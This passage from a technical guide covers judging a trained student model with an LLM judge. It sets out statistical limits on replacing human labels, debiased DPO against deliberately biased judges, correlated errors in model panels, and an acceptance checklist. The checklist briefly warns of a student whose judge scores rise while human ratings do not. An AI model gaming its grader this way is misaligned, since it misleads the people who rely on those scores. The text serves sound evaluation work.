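People also need to label fresh answers during training. Fifty labels give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse in quality but not a slow decline. Comparing the model's new answers with an earlier version's answers to the same prompts detects smaller changes. Measures such as advantage correlation can't replace human labels, because they compare a proxy grader with the teacher and miss faults that neither one detects.

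### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, even the best correction of its grades helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would, however many answers the judge grades.

The proof has two steps. The first uses the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, with good coded as 1 and bad as 0. The judge's verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in the human labels, and only more human labels can reduce the uncertainty from the rest. Dorner and colleagues use a general statistical bound to show that no unbiased estimate combining n human labels with the judge's verdicts can be more precise than an estimate from n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference comes close to this bound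 when the judge grades many answers.

The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right no more often than the student. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, it rejects all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones, so ρ² is 0.44 and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. That number approaches 2 as bad answers become rarer. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything, so it is right 90% of the time but its verdicts don't help tell good answers from bad ones.

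The theorem assumes verdicts of good or bad, a judge that is right at least half the time, labels for a random sample of answers, and an unbiased estimate that ignores the content of the prompts. It doesn't apply where judging is much easier than answering, which may be true for a judge with a carefully checked reference.

In tests on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gain was often well below a factor of two. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain somewhat.

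A teacher is usually better than its student, at least at first, so the limit may not apply. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 15.5% of answers and the student on 30%. A more general version of the theorem allows a gain of up to about four in that case, but the actual gain is only 1.6 because the judge accepts many bad answers. The possible savings shrink as the student's error rate falls toward the teacher's.

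Whether the judge is worth using for the final estimate depends on the prices of verdicts and labels. Here, its 5,000 verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 110 extra labels would. At the prices in *TS-Align*, the verdicts would be cheaper, at $2.50 against $33 for the labels. But in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a high-quality label cost only about 16 times as much as a judge's score, so the money for 5,000 verdicts would be better spent on labels, since it would buy about 310 of them.

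### Correcting the training itself

Human labels can also correct the judge's bias while the student learns, but simply adding a few to the judge's labels and running DPO on the mixture has little effect. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and wrongly prefers the longer answer in 1,000 of them. If people label 200 similar pairs, they will contradict the judge on about 20, which is too few to offset the 1,000 wrong labels.

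Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the judge's effect on the loss and subtract it:

loss = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(judge's label) − (1/n) × Σ w × [ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label)]

Here ℓ is the DPO loss for one pair. The first sum covers the N pairs that only the judge labelled, and the second covers the n pairs that people labelled too. The bracket is zero when people and the judge agree, and when they disagree the correction pushes the student towards the human choice. Each of the 20 disagreements counts 50 times as much as one of the judge's labels, so on average they cancel the 1,000 mistakes.

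The weight w corrects for the human-labelled pairs coming from a different source than the judge's pairs. It is the probability of the two answers under the process that generated the judge's pairs, divided by their probability under the process that generated the human-labelled pairs. When these probabilities are unknown, a classifier trained to distinguish the two sources can estimate the ratio.

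Xia and colleagues tested this method, debiased DPO, with judges they had deliberately biased. One favoured the first answer, one favoured longer answers and one favoured text that it found probable. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time, and 20% of the pairs had target labels. The table gives the students' win rates:

| Task and evaluator | Labels simply mixed | Debiased DPO | Target labels for every pair |
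|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction gained 1.6 to 3.7 points over simple mixing and closed roughly 30% to 55% of the gap to full target labels. The dialogue gains are close to the margin of error, and the margins don't include differences between training runs.

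None of the labels in these comparisons came from people. A reward model supplied the target labels for the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks. GPT-6 Luna had no part in the training, so it is the more independent evaluator. With target labels for only 5% of the summary data, which is still over 700 labels, the gain was 2.4 points with Haiku as the evaluator but 0.4 with Luna. A second method, which doesn't rely on DPO's assumptions about preferences, had mixed results when Luna evaluated it.

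If a team has only 200 labels, it is probably better to use them for testing. If it can collect 1,000 or more and knows that its judge is biased, the corrected loss is worth trying. Labels used in training can't also be used for the final test.

### Can a panel of models replace people?

A majority vote of three judges who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 80% of the time if they always made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that real judges are close to the second case.

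One study compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on material that people had already graded. Decision models choose among permitted answers and give probabilities but write no text. The study took each decision model's 12 most confident mistakes from each of seven sets with graded scales, which gave 84 cases per model. The median verdict of the three language models repeated Decider's mistake in 73 cases and Jev's in 82.

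Judges would repeat some of each other's mistakes by chance, because they have similar habits, such as giving low grades. Of the language models' individual verdicts, 86.5% repeated the Decider's mistake, compared with 47.9% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the mistakes. A panel's median was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge in any of the tests.

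Some of these "mistakes" may not be mistakes. Human graders were unanimous in only 5 of the Decider's 72 cases that several people had graded, so the models may have agreed on a defensible reading that most of the graders didn't share. Health answers provide a cleaner test, because physicians agreed unanimously on nearly all of the sampled cases. They show that the overlap is real but that its size varies a lot between judges. The language models repeated 32 of 36 possible mistakes by Jev, compared with 10 expected by chance, and 16 of 36 by the Decider, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

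A panel is still useful for finding answers that people should check, since disagreement between judges is a sign of difficulty. Feng, Wang and colleagues found that panels can make verdicts up to 15% more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

### Accepting or rejecting the student

The team should write down its pass mark before anyone labels the final answers. It should then accept the student only if all of these hold:

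1. The labels cover the finished student's answers to prompts that played no part in training or in adjusting the judge.
2. The people who labelled them agreed with each other well above chance. If they didn't, the team should clarify the instructions and label again.
3. The lower end of the interval for the share of good answers is above the pass mark. In the example, 71% with a margin of 5.1 points passes a mark of 65% but not one of 70%, although the judge's raw 80% would pass both.
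4. People prefer the student to the model it would replace, on the same prompts and without knowing which is which. If they prefer it on 110 prompts and the old model on 70, it wins 61% of the decided cases, with a margin of 7 points.
5. No important group of prompts has become worse. A better average can hide worse answers to drug questions.
6. Dangerous answers are rare enough. Finding none in n random answers only shows that the true rate is probably below 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 answers and 5% for 60. A stricter limit needs more labels on the risky prompts.
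7. People's ratings rose along with the judge's during training. If only the judge's rose, the team should go back to an earlier version of the student.
8. Someone has read the bad answers that the judge accepted, 24 of them in the example, and found no serious fault in common. If many leave out the same warning, the team should correct the references and the rubric, then train again.
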